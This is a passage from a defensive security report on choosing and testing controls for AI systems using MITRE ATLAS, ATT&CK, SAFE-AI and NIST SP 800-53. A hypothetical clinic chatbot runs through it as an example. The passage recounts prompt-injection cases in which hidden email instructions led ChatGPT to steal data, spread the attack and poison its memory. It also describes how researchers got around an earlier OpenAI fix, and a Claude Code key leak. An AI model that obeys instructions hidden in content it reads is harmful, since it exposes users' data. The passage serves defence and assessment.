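Here *c*(*s*) is the cost of reliably blocking step *s*. Standard software can solve this problem quickly, even for large diagrams, if each step needs its own control. When one control blocks several steps, the team must again choose a covering set, but of paths instead of techniques.

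This changes the choice for the ChatGPT attack. One mitigation in ATLAS, M0030, restricts an agent's use of tools once untrusted data has entered the conversation. MITRE suggests blocking automatic tool calls at that point or asking the user to confirm them. Coverage alone gives no reason to choose M0030 here, because the permission mitigations cover the same two techniques in the attack and one more. But M0030 acts at the step shared by the theft and the spread, and it would apply even though the user was allowed to read and send email. For the clinic, the equivalent rule might be that the chatbot can't change a booking after reading an email unless the patient confirms the change.

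The earliest step that all three harms share is ChatGPT following the hidden instructions. Blocking that step would stop all three, but this is hard to do reliably because the defence has to recognise malicious instructions in ordinary language.

A team can include this uncertainty by giving each control a reliability *r*, the share of attempts it stops. If a harm has only one path and the controls on it fail independently, then

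expected loss = loss × (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × …

Suppose that the theft would cause 100 units of loss, the spread 60 and the poisoned memory 40, and that the attack succeeds unless a control stops it.

| Controls | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| A filter that stops half of the hidden instructions | 0.5 × 200 = 100 |
| A restriction that stops 80% of the malicious tool calls | 0.2 × 160 + 40 = 72 |
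| Both, if they fail independently | 0.5 × 72 = 36 |

The restriction reduces expected loss more than the filter does, even though it leaves one harm untouched. The estimate in the last row is optimistic. If every attack that gets past the restriction also gets past the filter, the expected loss with both is 52. This could easily happen if both controls depend on language models that the same wording can fool.

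### When attackers find another route

A path diagram made from a case study shows only the routes that the researchers took. Before this attack, OpenAI had blocked one route by stopping ChatGPT from building or altering web addresses, which earlier attackers could have used to carry stolen data. The researchers got around this by giving ChatGPT a ready-made list of addresses to choose from. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI patched the vulnerability on 16 December 2025.

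The earlier fix acted on a step near the end of the data theft. It left open several ways to get data out and did nothing to stop the attack from spreading, which it did through email rather than web addresses.

In the Claude Code Action case, Anthropic blocked the attack at an earlier step. MITRE lists four ways the stolen key could have been sent out, so blocking one would have left three. Anthropic instead stopped Claude's file-reading tool from opening the sensitive system files that exposed the key. This restriction is much narrower than blocking the tool altogether, which would have made a coding agent nearly useless. It only prevents access to the key through those files, so a company that also stored the key in an ordinary file would have to protect that copy separately.

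A team should add the attack routes it can imagine to those in the published cases, then look for a set of controls that blocks every route. Connecting a new tool to the system can create a new route, so the team needs to repeat the exercise each time it connects one.

### What happened with conventional systems

The study by Rahman and Williams is the closest precedent for choosing controls from ATLAS by coverage. They took 298 controls from NIST SP 800-53, the American government's security standard, and 188 ATT&CK techniques, and used an existing table from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense that shows which controls mitigate which techniques. They also had lists of the techniques used by 125 criminal groups and 544 pieces of malicious software.

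Only 101 of the controls were linked to any technique, and 53 of the techniques had no control. Rahman and Williams scored each of the 101 on six measures, including the number of techniques it mitigates, the number of alternative controls for those techniques, and the share of each attacker's techniques that it covers. An algorithm then sorted the controls into two groups, putting controls with similar scores together.

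| | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 20 | 81 |
| Techniques covered, out of 135 with any control | 134 | 111 |
| Average share of an attacker's techniques covered | 72% | 54% |

They recommend the twenty controls as a starting point for organisations that have none. The list includes system monitoring, secure configuration, limits on users' privileges and protection against malicious code.

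System monitoring alone scores 71%, so the other nineteen controls add only about one percentage point to reach the 72%. They raise the number of techniques covered from 120 to 134, but the result depends heavily on one very broad control that has to detect an attack and prompt someone to respond. For the same reason, a team using ATLAS should calculate its coverage with and without logging.

Grouping controls by similar scores also doesn't necessarily produce the smallest useful set. A control can be in the top group because it covers many techniques, even if the other nineteen controls already cover all of those techniques. The greedy method would probably cover 134 techniques with fewer controls.

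Overlap is much greater in Rahman and Williams's data than in ATLAS. Their 135 techniques have an average of 14 controls each, whereas the 71 linked techniques in ATLAS have an average of 2.8 mitigations. One technique, the theft of badly secured credentials, has 35 controls. The links don't show whether these are 35 alternatives or 35 partial measures that only work in combination. Rahman and Williams lean towards the second reading and warn that organisations may need several controls for one technique.

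### A risk weight that changed little

Rahman and Williams also weighted the techniques by risk. Their likelihood is the share of the 669 attackers that use a technique. For severity, they count the tactics *C* from which attackers also use other techniques alongside it, then adjust for how often this happens:

risk = likelihood × *C* × *e*^(−*h*/8)

Here *h* is the average chance that the technique does *not* occur with each of those tactics. In the paper's small example, two attackers both run commands through a system's built-in command line. This technique occurs alongside techniques from four tactics, each half of the time, so its risk is 1 × 4 × *e*^(−0.5/8) = 3.76. Only one attacker uses phishing, always alongside a technique from one tactic, so its risk is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5.

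Since *h* lies between 0 and 1, the last factor can only vary between 0.88 and 1. Severity therefore depends almost entirely on the number of tactics, and it doesn't account for money, data or health. A technique that destroys a hospital's records would score low if attackers rarely combined it with anything else.

The eight controls with the most linked techniques were also the top eight by risk, in a slightly different order. Rahman and Williams conclude that the simple count of techniques is the most important of their measures. This is reassuring for a team that can't estimate risk, but the two rankings may not agree as closely under other weights. The risk score adds up the risk of every technique that a control covers, which favors broad controls, and the weights come from the same lists of techniques. In the ATLAS example above, weights based on what each technique contributes to an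 attack moved one mitigation from third place to eighth.

Four of the ten riskiest techniques had no control. All four are ways of finding out about a system after breaking in, such as listing its files, and attackers often do this with the system's ordinary functions. A method that chooses controls by the techniques they cover can't choose a defence for these four, however it weights them.

The study leaves out cost and installation time. Rahman and Williams suggest feeding their scores into other methods that account for budget. System monitoring would be an interesting test of those methods, because it ranks first on nearly every measure but requires someone to watch the system all year round.

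### The Community Defense Model

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, considers cost more directly. It sorts its recommended measures, called Safeguards, into three groups by cost and difficulty, and recommends that every organisation start with the cheapest and easiest group. CIS's *Introducing the Community Defense Model* sets out a way to compare the Safeguards' benefits with their costs.

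CIS built the first version in four steps:

1. It used Verizon's annual report on data breaches and other sources to choose five important types of attack: web-application hacking, misuse by insiders, malware, ransomware and targeted intrusions.
2. It listed the ATT&CK techniques that an attacker needs for each type.
3. It went through ATT&CK's mitigations for those techniques to find which Safeguards help.
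4. It added up what the Safeguards achieve together.

Choosing five types of attack is a simple way to weight techniques, because only those that appear in at least one of the five count. It also groups the techniques by attack, although the published percentages are still based on the number of techniques rather than the number of attacks interrupted.

In the first version, released in August 2020, CIS (2020) found that its full list mitigated about 83% of ATT&CK techniques. The cheapest group then had 43 Safeguards. For version 2.0, CIS also matched Safeguards to sub-techniques. It stopped assuming that a Safeguard helps against every technique under a broad ATT&CK mitigation, and matched each Safeguard only to the techniques it can mitigate or detect. ATLAS has no such step, so a team using it would have to check which techniques its own controls can mitigate or detect.

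CIS (2021) reported that the 153 Safeguards in the newer list defend against about 86% of ATT&CK's techniques and sub-techniques. The rise from 83% doesn't show that the Safeguards improved, because both the list and the unit of counting changed.

A more useful comparison for a team with little money covers only the techniques in the five types of attack. CIS found that the cheapest group defends against 77% of these techniques and the full list against 91%, so the two more expensive groups together add only 14 percentage points. They may still be worth buying, since they could cover the techniques that would do the most damage, or add a second layer of defence against techniques that the cheap Safeguards stop only some of the time.

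CIS was assessing its own product, and its percentages, like all coverage figures, don't measure the share of attacks stopped. A defence against 77% of techniques may stop far fewer than 77% of attacks, or far more if it blocks a step that most attacks need. CIS singles out one Safeguard, a process for keeping systems securely configured, as a linchpin. Secure configuration also came second by number of techniques in Rahman and Williams's study, although the two analyses aren't fully independent because both rely on ATT&CK's mitigations.

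In June, CIS's *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026) announced that version 3.0 would be released later that year and promised a new approach to defence. The 2021 version can help protect the ordinary computers around a machine-learning system. The clinic could use the cheapest group to protect its staff accounts and servers. However, the five types of attack don't include prompt injection, so the clinic would still need ATLAS or its own path diagram to choose defences for the chatbot.

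## Turning a listed mitigation into a tested control

Suppose the clinic has chosen two mitigations from ATLAS, guardrails and agent permissions, for its chatbot. It can't buy or audit either one as written. It still has to decide what each should stop, where in the system each belongs and how to tell whether each works.

### Why nobody can audit "guardrails"

MITRE's July 2026 entry on guardrails has eight examples, which could take these forms at the clinic:

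| Type of guardrail | What it might mean for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Input moderation | Screen patients' chat messages for jailbreak attempts |
| Output moderation | Scan replies for unsafe medical advice |
| Policy enforcement | Keep the chatbot to bookings and opening hours |
| Tool and action checks | Check each booking change before it happens |
| Retrieval checks | Look for hidden instructions in emails before the model reads them |
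| Factual checks | Compare the opening hours in a reply with the clinic's own list |
| Protection of sensitive data | Remove other patients' details from replies |
| Output format checks | Accept a booking date only in a fixed format |

If the clinic bought a product that moderates the chat window, it could truthfully tell an auditor that it has guardrails, but the product would do nothing about instructions hidden in an email. The clinic also has to choose between fixed rules and a second model that judges the text, two options that fail in different ways.

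MITRE's entry for tool checks includes human approval and the validation of inputs and outputs, which ATLAS also lists as separate mitigations, so a team might count one product as three mitigations. The entry also gives the wrong code for logging (M0021, which belongs to written guidelines, instead of M0024), so a team that copies codes into a spreadsheet should check them.

An auditor needs a statement that a test could show to be false, such as "Before the model reads an email, a filter removes any text that a person could not see." Someone can test this by sending the clinic an email with white text on a white background and checking whether the filter removes it.

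### Stating the control and naming its owner

Agent permissions are easier to pin down. The clinic needs M0026, the version for privileged or shared agents, because its chatbot deals with all its patients. MITRE recommends giving such an agent only the permissions it needs for its task, but only the clinic can work out which those are. It might write:

> While a patient is logged in, the chatbot can read that patient's messages and can view, move or cancel that patient's bookings. It can do nothing else. The booking software enforces these limits by checking the patient's login.

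The booking software has to take the patient's identity from the login and ignore any identity that the model supplies. If the chatbot had a single account with access to every patient, and the model filled in the patient's number each time, a malicious instruction could make it use a different number. MITRE has a related mitigation for shared tools, M0028, in which a tool takes on the identity and restrictions of the agent that calls it.

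The owner should be someone who can change these permissions and will hear about changes to the booking software. At the clinic, that is probably the person who manages the booking system. Naming "IT" as the owner would be too vague, and the company that supplies the language model can't see what the booking software allows.

Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report on securing systems that contain AI, that an organisation and its AI provider usually share responsibility for the controls on an AI service. They call these hybrid controls and advise organisations to establish exactly which parts the provider handles. The clinic, for example, controls what the chatbot can do to bookings, but only the provider can keep the clinic's conversations separate from those of its other customers.

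### Mapping the control to a standard

An auditor or insurer may never have heard of ATLAS but is likely to know an established security standard. If the clinic maps its rule to that standard, it can use the same evidence for both ATLAS and the standard.

SAFE-AI maps threats to controls in NIST SP 800-53, the same standard that Rahman and Williams used. Kressel and colleagues wrote it mainly for people who secure or assess information systems under NIST's rules. They divide a system into four elements:

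- the environment, meaning the infrastructure, network and storage
- the AI platform, meaning the application, the AI software and the operating system
- the AI model
- the AI data used to train and tune the model

The main table has 40 threats. For each one, it describes the concern, lists the relevant controls under each element and explains what risk remains. It also names related ATLAS techniques. Altogether, Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls that AI may affect.

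The closest match to the clinic's rule is the threat "Excessive Agency", in which an AI component has more access or freedom to act than it needs.

| Element | Controls for Excessive Agency |
|---|---|
| Environment | AC-06 Least Privilege, CM-07 Least Functionality |
| AI platform | AC-05 Separation of Duties, AC-06 Least Privilege, CM-07 Least Functionality |
| AI model | CM-07 Least Functionality |
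| AI data | None |

The clinic's rule belongs under AC-06 for the AI platform. Removing booking functions the chatbot never uses would belong under CM-07. NIST includes AC-06 in its baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems but not low-impact ones, so a clinic that classified its chatbot as low impact would have to add this control itself.

SAFE-AI has no entry for M0026 because it starts from threats and MITRE added M0026 to ATLAS six months after the report came out. Technique AML.T0053 links the two. ATLAS now calls this technique AI Agent Tool Invocation, but SAFE-AI uses an older name, LLM Plugin Compromise, so a team that searched by name would miss the match.

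SAFE-AI also suggests interview questions for assessors. For AC-06, an assessor asks what permissions each plugin has and how the organisation prevents excessive privilege. The sample answer has blanks for the details. A completed answer is evidence that the clinic has written its permissions down, but someone still has to check that the booking software enforces them.

Parts of the table seem to come from work on one system. The entry on manipulated content discusses Google's DocumentAI, and the entry on evading a model mentions forms sent to the IRS, the American tax agency. Other organisations should check whether the controls in those rows suit them.

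### What gets lost in the mapping

AC-06 appears under ten of the 40 threats, including the loss of models, insider threats and indirect prompt injection, and each of those ten also has other controls. It is easy to read too much into a many-to-many mapping like this.

Suppose the bank restricts which engineers can delete its model files and records AC-06 as complete. If it later adds a customer-service agent, a manager who looks up Excessive Agency will find AC-06 marked complete, even though nobody has limited what the agent can do. Kressel and colleagues reduce this risk by asking different questions about each element, but this doesn't help if someone copies only the code "AC-06" into a compliance spreadsheet.

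Joining two mappings makes the problem worse. M0026 corresponds to AC-06, and SAFE-AI lists AC-06 as a control against the loss of models. Software that followed both links would wrongly list limiting a chatbot's access to bookings as a way to help protect the bank's model files from deletion.

A team that keeps only the control codes for a threat can also lose advice given in the threat's description. In their description of Excessive Agency, Kressel and colleagues recommend human approval for all of an AI component's actions, but none of the three controls they list for that threat is specifically about human approval. The closest control in the report, AC-04(09) on human reviews, appears only under a different threat, the permissions of robots that automate office work.

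SAFE-AI and ATLAS also disagree about indirect prompt injection. SAFE-AI lists least privilege as a control against it, while ATLAS doesn't link agent permissions to prompt injection. Both positions are reasonable, because limiting a chatbot's permissions won't stop it from following hidden instructions but will reduce the damage when it does. A simple link between a control and an attack doesn't show whether the control prevents the attack or only limits the damage.

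Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025), which maps NIST's AI risk framework to another set of controls, labels the type of each relationship. For example, "intersects with" means that two requirements overlap only in part. An optional column records the strength of the relationship, but even a strong relationship wouldn't show that either requirement stops attackers.

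### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is working on something that could save the clinic much of this effort. An overlay is a ready-made selection of SP 800-53 controls, adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five overlays:

- using generative models such as chat assistants
- using and fine-tuning predictive models
- using a single agent
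- using several agents together
- security controls for developers

NIST renamed the COSAiS project on 20 October 2026 because an executive order required the switch from "AI" to "SI". On that date, the project's page had a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay from January 2026. NIST (2026) plans to include the outline's content in the reports NISTIR 8605 and 8605A.

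The bank can read a discussion draft about systems like its fraud model, but the clinic has none for agents. NIST (2025) also suggested mapping SP 800-53 to its guidance for AI developers, but only if it had the resources. For now, the clinic can start from SAFE-AI and note which version of each document it used.

### Testing the permissions and recording the result

For all seven techniques and sub-techniques linked to M0026, MITRE says the permissions can limit what an attacker does "if the agent is compromised". The test should therefore begin with a compromised agent. In a copy of the system filled with invented patients, the tester can use the chatbot's credentials to send requests straight to the booking software, without having to trick the model.

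MITRE's advice on red-team testing of an agent's tools helps with the choice of requests. It suggests trying to use unauthorised tools, supply unsafe values, exceed the user's privileges and chain several tools together. MITRE also advises testers to define success before they start. Here is what a first test might look like, with invented results:

| Request, with one patient logged in | Expected | Result |
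|---|---|---|
| Read that patient's messages | Allowed | Allowed |
| Move that patient's booking | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read another patient's messages | Refused | Refused |
| Cancel another patient's booking | Refused | Refused |
| Export the whole week's appointments | Refused | **Allowed** |

The two requests that should succeed test whether the control has broken the service. The export succeeded when it should have failed, perhaps because the booking software has a reporting function that nobody realised the chatbot could reach. The owner removes that permission, and the tester repeats all five requests, because a fix can break something else. The clinic keeps both sets of results, with the date and the software version.

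It also records what the control leaves exposed. A message with hidden instructions could still make the chatbot cancel the logged-in patient's own appointment, which the chatbot has permission to do. The clinic can accept this risk or ask the patient to confirm each cancellation. Either way, someone should sign the decision and set a date to review it. Kressel and colleagues warn that it may be hard to foresee every way an AI component's freedom to act could cause trouble, so the clinic should repeat the test whenever it gives the chatbot a new tool.

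A permission check is easier to test than a guardrail. The booking software should treat the same request the same way every time, so if it refuses a request once, that is good evidence that it will refuse it again, as long as nobody changes the software or its settings. A guardrail such as a filter for malicious language has to deal with wording that nobody has tried yet. In evaluations in 2025 and 2026, prompt-injection defences that worked against known attacks often failed against attackers who adapted to them. If the clinic's email filter blocks a hundred old prompts from the internet, that is only weak evidence that it will block an attacker who has studied it.

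### Strength, cost, side effects and shared failures

ATLAS links mitigations to techniques without rating how well they work. The wording of its explanations gives only a rough indication. MITRE writes that permissions "can limit" the misuse of an agent's tools, that user confirmation "can prevent" their automatic use, and that logging helps to detect malicious calls. But it also writes that validation "can prevent" prompt injections, without giving any figures, so the verbs are not a reliable scale. A team's own test results are much better evidence, and the team should store them beside the links in its copy of the matrix.

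Some important conditions appear only in a mitigation's main description, so a reader who looks only at the links could miss them. For example, MITRE warns in one description that limits on queries may not help against attacks that need few requests, or against attackers who work on an offline copy of the model.

The burden of applying a control is missing too. In its entry on human approval, MITRE acknowledges that the burden of extra approvals may conflict with the security benefits, and suggests closer oversight for actions with more serious consequences. That is more practical than SAFE-AI's recommendation to require approval for everything. Suppose the chatbot makes 400 booking changes a day, 40 of them cancellations, and a receptionist needs 30 seconds to approve each change. Approving them all would take three hours and 20 minutes, while approving only the cancellations would take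 20 minutes.

A control can also have side effects. A receptionist who approves 400 changes a day may soon stop reading them. MITRE warns that fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour a model learned earlier, so the clinic could weaken one of its other mitigations by fine-tuning its model to handle bookings better, even if it changes no security settings.

Finally, two controls may fail together. ATLAS lists the permissions of the chatbot and the permissions of its booking tool as separate mitigations, and they share links to five techniques and sub-techniques. At the clinic, both depend on the patient's login. If the login service confuses two patients, both controls will allow the chatbot to open the wrong person's bookings. The matrix shows two layers of protection, but the clinic has only one against that fault. Writing down what each control depends on would reveal the shared dependency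 before it causes an incident.

### Different labels for the same behaviour

Conventional security is a good place to test how useful a link between a defence and a technique is, because vendors have spent years labelling their products with ATT&CK techniques. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined the rules that three commercial products use to detect attacks on computers. They compared the labels on each product's rules, as of October 2022, with the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK.

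| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Counting only high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | No risk scores available |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |

Counting only the rules that the vendors themselves rate as high risk roughly halves coverage for Splunk and Elastic. Analysts are less likely to look at alerts from the other rules, so the headline figures overstate what a customer gets in practice. Carbon Black uses severity scores instead of risk scores, and its coverage falls less, from 55% to 46%. Sigma, a collection of volunteer-contributed rules, covers 79% of the techniques but may lack a uniform process for checking quality.

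None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Virkud and colleagues read MITRE's descriptions of these to find out why. For 21 of them, the suggested detection methods were ineffective, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Others happen on systems that this kind of product doesn't monitor. A vendor could raise its coverage by adding weak rules for some of these techniques, but its customers would mostly get more false alarms.

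The technique labels were inconsistent across products. Virkud and colleagues found 37 named threats, such as a piece of malware or a hacking group, that appeared in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared any technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one threat.

Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because a hacking group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different parts of its behaviour. It is more worrying that vendors can also label the same behaviour differently. Elastic and Splunk each have a rule that raises an alert when someone runs nslookup, a Windows program for looking up internet addresses, with certain options. The rules are almost identical, except that Splunk's includes one more option. Yet Elastic labels the behaviour as Command and Control, which means communicating with a compromised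 computer, while Splunk labels it as Exfiltration, which means stealing data.

Both labels are defensible, but they mislead people who use them to measure coverage. Suppose a company has Elastic and no rule for the technique that Splunk chose, so its matrix shows a gap. If it bought Splunk to fill the gap, it would get nearly the same rule under a different label.

A MITRE staff member told Virkud and colleagues that inconsistent labels might not be a problem and could even be good. The researchers agree that experienced analysts can cope with such differences when they use the labels to explain an alert, but they object to using the labels as a score. A company that assesses cyber risk told them that its customers sometimes took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

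The products have changed since 2022, so the percentages are out of date, but labelling is still difficult. Two people at the clinic could file the same rule about the chatbot under general misuse of an agent's tools or under sending data out through those tools. They should write down how they chose, so that the next person chooses the same way.

### Looking behind a green square

Many security teams show their coverage as a heatmap, a copy of the matrix with covered techniques in green and the rest in red. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) proposes two measures that show what coverage a green square represents. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense produced the work with several companies, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike.

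Implementation coverage is the share of the known ways of carrying out a technique that a team's rules can detect. For example, attackers often create a scheduled task on Windows so that their code runs later. They can do this with PowerShell (a command tool), with a program called schtasks.exe, or by editing the Registry, where Windows stores its settings. Feffer calls each distinct way an implementation. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules can detect two, its implementation coverage is 25%.

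Detection quality has two parts, robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or manipulate the signal a rule relies on. Precision is how well that signal separates attacks from normal activity.

This invented example has two rules for scheduled tasks. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks.

| | Rule A: a task name used by known malware | Rule B: any newly created task |
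|---|---|---|
| Implementations detected | 1 and 2 | 1 to 6 |
| Implementation coverage | 2/8 = 25% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Robustness | Low, because the attacker can change the name | High, because the attacker has to create a task |
| Alerts in a month | 10, of which 9 are real | 300, of which 12 are real |
| Precision | 90% | 4% |

Together, the rules detect six of the eight implementations, so coverage is 75%. Rule A adds nothing to that figure, because Rule B also detects the two implementations that Rule A does. But if the analysts get tired of checking 300 alerts a month and switch Rule B off, coverage drops to 25%, while the square on the heatmap stays green. An attacker can then get past Rule A by renaming the task.

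Feffer doesn't give a formula for combining the measures, and a simple average would hide the fact that neither rule is both robust and precise. The team might improve Rule B by ignoring tasks that its own software installers create. If that removed 240 false alarms and no real alerts, 12 of the remaining 60 alerts would be real and precision would rise to 20%.

The Center has built a calculator that scores rules automatically from the log data they use. Its list of implementations comes from ATT&CK and a public library of attack tests, and a language model helped break the tests into steps. The list can include only implementations that somebody has described, so when researchers find a ninth way to create a task, a score of 6/8 becomes 6/9 even though the company's defences haven't changed. The score also gives every implementation the same weight, even if attackers nearly always use one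 of them.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense published case studies of Windows detection rules. One looks at the behaviour of the Chinese state-backed hacking group Volt Typhoon and shows how high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage and detection quality.

The calculator works with ATT&CK, so it won't score the clinic's chatbot, but the clinic can count implementations by hand. Malicious instructions might reach the chatbot through the chat window, the text of an email, an attachment or a booking note. If the clinic has tested its filter only on the chat window and the text of emails, it has tested two of the four routes and still has attachments and booking notes to test.

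## Whether the matrices help teams decide

The clinic has now filtered the techniques, ranked them, chosen mitigations and tested a control. That takes a lot of staff time, and a manager could reasonably ask whether the team would have made the same choices without ATLAS.

People who recommend the matrices may be making any of four claims: that teams use them, that teams find more threats with them, that teams choose better controls with them, or that fewer attacks succeed as a result. A survey can test the first claim. Testing the second and third requires comparing people who have the matrices with people who don't, and testing the fourth requires records of attacks.

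Many large companies use ATT&CK, but there is less evidence that such catalogues help teams choose controls. One small experiment, which used older catalogues, suggests that they help people who already know about security to find threats and propose controls. A search of research preprints from 2025 onwards found no trial of ATLAS itself.

### How many teams use them

In 2020, McAfee, which sells security software, and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed security leaders and analysts at 325 companies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each company had at least 1,000 employees.

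| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Use ATT&CK | More than 80% |
| Use it to find gaps in the security products they have installed | 57% |
| Use it for threat modelling | 54% |
| Are highly confident that their products will detect the techniques in it | 49% |
| Say their greatest challenge is that it doesn't work with their security products | About 45% |
| Find it difficult to match events on their systems to its techniques | 43% |
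| Agree that adopting the cloud version will improve their cloud security | 87% |

This is good evidence that ATT&CK was widely used in large companies by 2020. The 57% who used it to look for gaps were doing something close to choosing controls, although the figure doesn't measure how well they chose.

The last row reports an opinion about the future, but McAfee's headline was that the study "Finds MITRE ATT&CK Improves Cloud Security". In the report's summary, hosted by DLT, the Berkeley researchers write only that most of their subjects "believe" a unified framework would improve their processes and outcomes. McAfee also reported that 81% of respondents experience the cloud matrix's techniques "on a regular—even daily—basis", but that figure includes people who see them once a year.

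The survey says nothing about small organisations like the clinic, and it came out before ATLAS had its name.

Microsoft's figure of 25 out of 28 organisations without the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems is somewhat uncertain. The original paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft (2020), gives that figure in its introduction. Its findings give 22 out of 25, leaving out three government organisations that didn't answer the question satisfactorily. The larger figure probably counts those three as lacking the tools. Both figures are nearly nine in ten, but only 22 organisations are known to have said they lacked the tools.

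Microsoft's interviews show a need for help, but they can't show whether teams use a matrix, because the interviews took place before the first matrix for machine learning existed. The paper proposed building one by extending ATT&CK. The sample left out start-ups and had more security-conscious organisations than usual, with ten of the 28 in cybersecurity, yet only five said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning.

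In April, Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy that regularly rates tools and methods, placed ATLAS under "Assess", which means worth exploring and ranks below "Trial" and "Adopt". The rating is a more recent but indirect sign of how far ATLAS has spread.

### An experiment in air-traffic control

*The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls in Security Risk Assessment* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) tested whether catalogues improve the results of a risk assessment. *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the work. It adds an experiment with students but reanalyses the 2015 results from professionals, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

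Fifteen professionals from Italian air-traffic companies took part in May 2014, in return for free training. Over two days, each worked alone on the plans for a remotely operated control tower, where controllers watch the runway through cameras and sensors instead of a window. The researchers told them what needed protecting, and each participant used the same step-by-step method to identify the threats and propose controls.

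Nine of the fifteen had some security knowledge. Five of these nine worked without a catalogue. The other four, and all six people with no security knowledge, received one of two catalogues:

| | Air-traffic catalogue | General catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | EUROCONTROL, the European air-navigation organisation | BSI, the German federal office for information security |
| Threats | 32 | 621 |
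| Controls | 51 | 1,444 |
| Length | 155 pages | About 2,500 pages |

Industry experts independent of the researchers then graded the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). A 2 meant that the threats or controls weren't specific to the tower, and a 3 meant that some of them were related to it. The researchers used grades instead of a count because anyone with a catalogue could copy a long list of irrelevant threats.

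| Group | People | Average grade for threats | Average grade for controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security knowledge, with a catalogue | 4 | 4.1 | 3.75 |
| Security knowledge, no catalogue | 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| No security knowledge, with a catalogue | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Among people with security knowledge, those with a catalogue scored about a grade higher for both threats and controls. The *p*-values were 0.02 and 0.03, so gaps this large would be unlikely if the catalogues made no difference.

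This result is encouraging, but it comes from nine people. Part of the gap could exist because the four with a catalogue happened to be better analysts. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only a large difference can pass the statistical test. The graders agreed only moderately (0.45 for threats and 0.47 for controls, where 1 is perfect agreement), although Labunets and colleagues found that the graders' written comments usually identified the same faults.

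### What it shows about non-experts

The 2015 paper reported that non-experts with a catalogue found threats and controls "of the same quality" as those found by security experts without one, but by 2023 the researchers were calling the same comparison inconclusive. The original finding, if true, would matter a great deal to the clinic, which may have no security specialist.

An ordinary statistical test found no significant difference between the two groups, but with only eleven people it could easily have missed a real one. To show that two groups are equivalent, researchers have to rule out a gap big enough to matter. Labunets and colleagues set the limit at 0.7 of a grade, based on how much answers typically vary in other studies with five-point scales. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the true average grades of the two groups, their test compares

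- the starting assumption: |μ₁ − μ₂| > 0.7
- what they hoped to show: |μ₁ − μ₂| ≤ 0.7

The observed gap was 0.3. The *p*-values were 0.15 for threats and 0.12 for controls, too high to reject the starting assumption at the usual threshold of 0.05. The true gap could therefore be zero or more than 0.7 in the experts' favour.

Even if the groups had been equivalent, the clinic would have little reason for reassurance, because the experts and non-experts both averaged between "poor" and "fair".

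The experiment also had no group of non-experts who worked without a catalogue, so we can't tell whether the catalogues raised the non-experts' grades to 2.5, made no difference, or lowered them by giving people too many options.

The students' results don't fill this gap, because all the students had a catalogue. Eighteen master's students worked in pairs on the same tower. The five pairs with the air-traffic catalogue averaged 3.3 for both threats and controls, and the four with the general one averaged 3.1 for threats and 3.6 for controls, so neither catalogue was clearly better. The students' grades look higher than those of many professionals, but the graders expected more from the professionals.

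### Feeling helped and being helped

After the task, participants rated how useful they had found the method. Among the professionals with security knowledge, those who had a catalogue had done much better work than those without, but they rated the method no more useful for finding threats. They gave it 3.6 out of 5, and those without a catalogue gave it 3.8.

The students showed the opposite pattern. Those who used the short air-traffic catalogue rated the method clearly more useful than those who used the long general one, although their work was no better overall.

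Labunets, whose doctoral thesis also covers these experiments, found a similar mismatch when comparing two risk assessment methods. Twenty-nine students each used one method based on diagrams and one based on text and tables. They strongly preferred the diagram-based method but found no more threats with it.

These results make the 87% in McAfee's survey hard to interpret. People who say a matrix will improve their security may be right, but looking at their work would be a much better test than asking their opinion.

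### Whether ATLAS would have the same effect

ATLAS has 178 techniques and sub-techniques and 37 mitigations, which makes it larger than the air-traffic catalogue and much smaller than the general one. A catalogue's size seems to affect how people work. One professional who had no catalogue watched colleagues use the general one and reported that "they were lost in the pages" and kept returning to the same two or three items. This is one person's impression, but it supports filtering ATLAS for a particular system before giving it to a team.

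Participants also liked having direct links from threats to controls. One who used the air-traffic catalogue said that after identifying a threat, "finding the controls was really a mechanical task". ATLAS has similar links, but 28 of its techniques have no mitigation, so someone who only follows the links would find no controls for those techniques.

Other research on reusing expert knowledge has mixed results. Labunets and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Yskout and others on security patterns, which are ready-made solutions to common design problems. The patterns didn't help software designers with limited security expertise produce more secure designs. They also cite a study in which a catalogue of software requirements and a systematic method worked significantly better together than either did alone. Everyone in the air-traffic experiment had a method, so a team that uses the ATLAS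 website without one may benefit less.

Researchers in this field don't always get the same results when they repeat the work. In one of Labunets's experiments, 28 students in 16 groups found about 50% more threats with diagrams than with a text-based method. A year later, different students found about 40% more good threats with a different text-based method than with diagrams, although that difference could have been due to chance.

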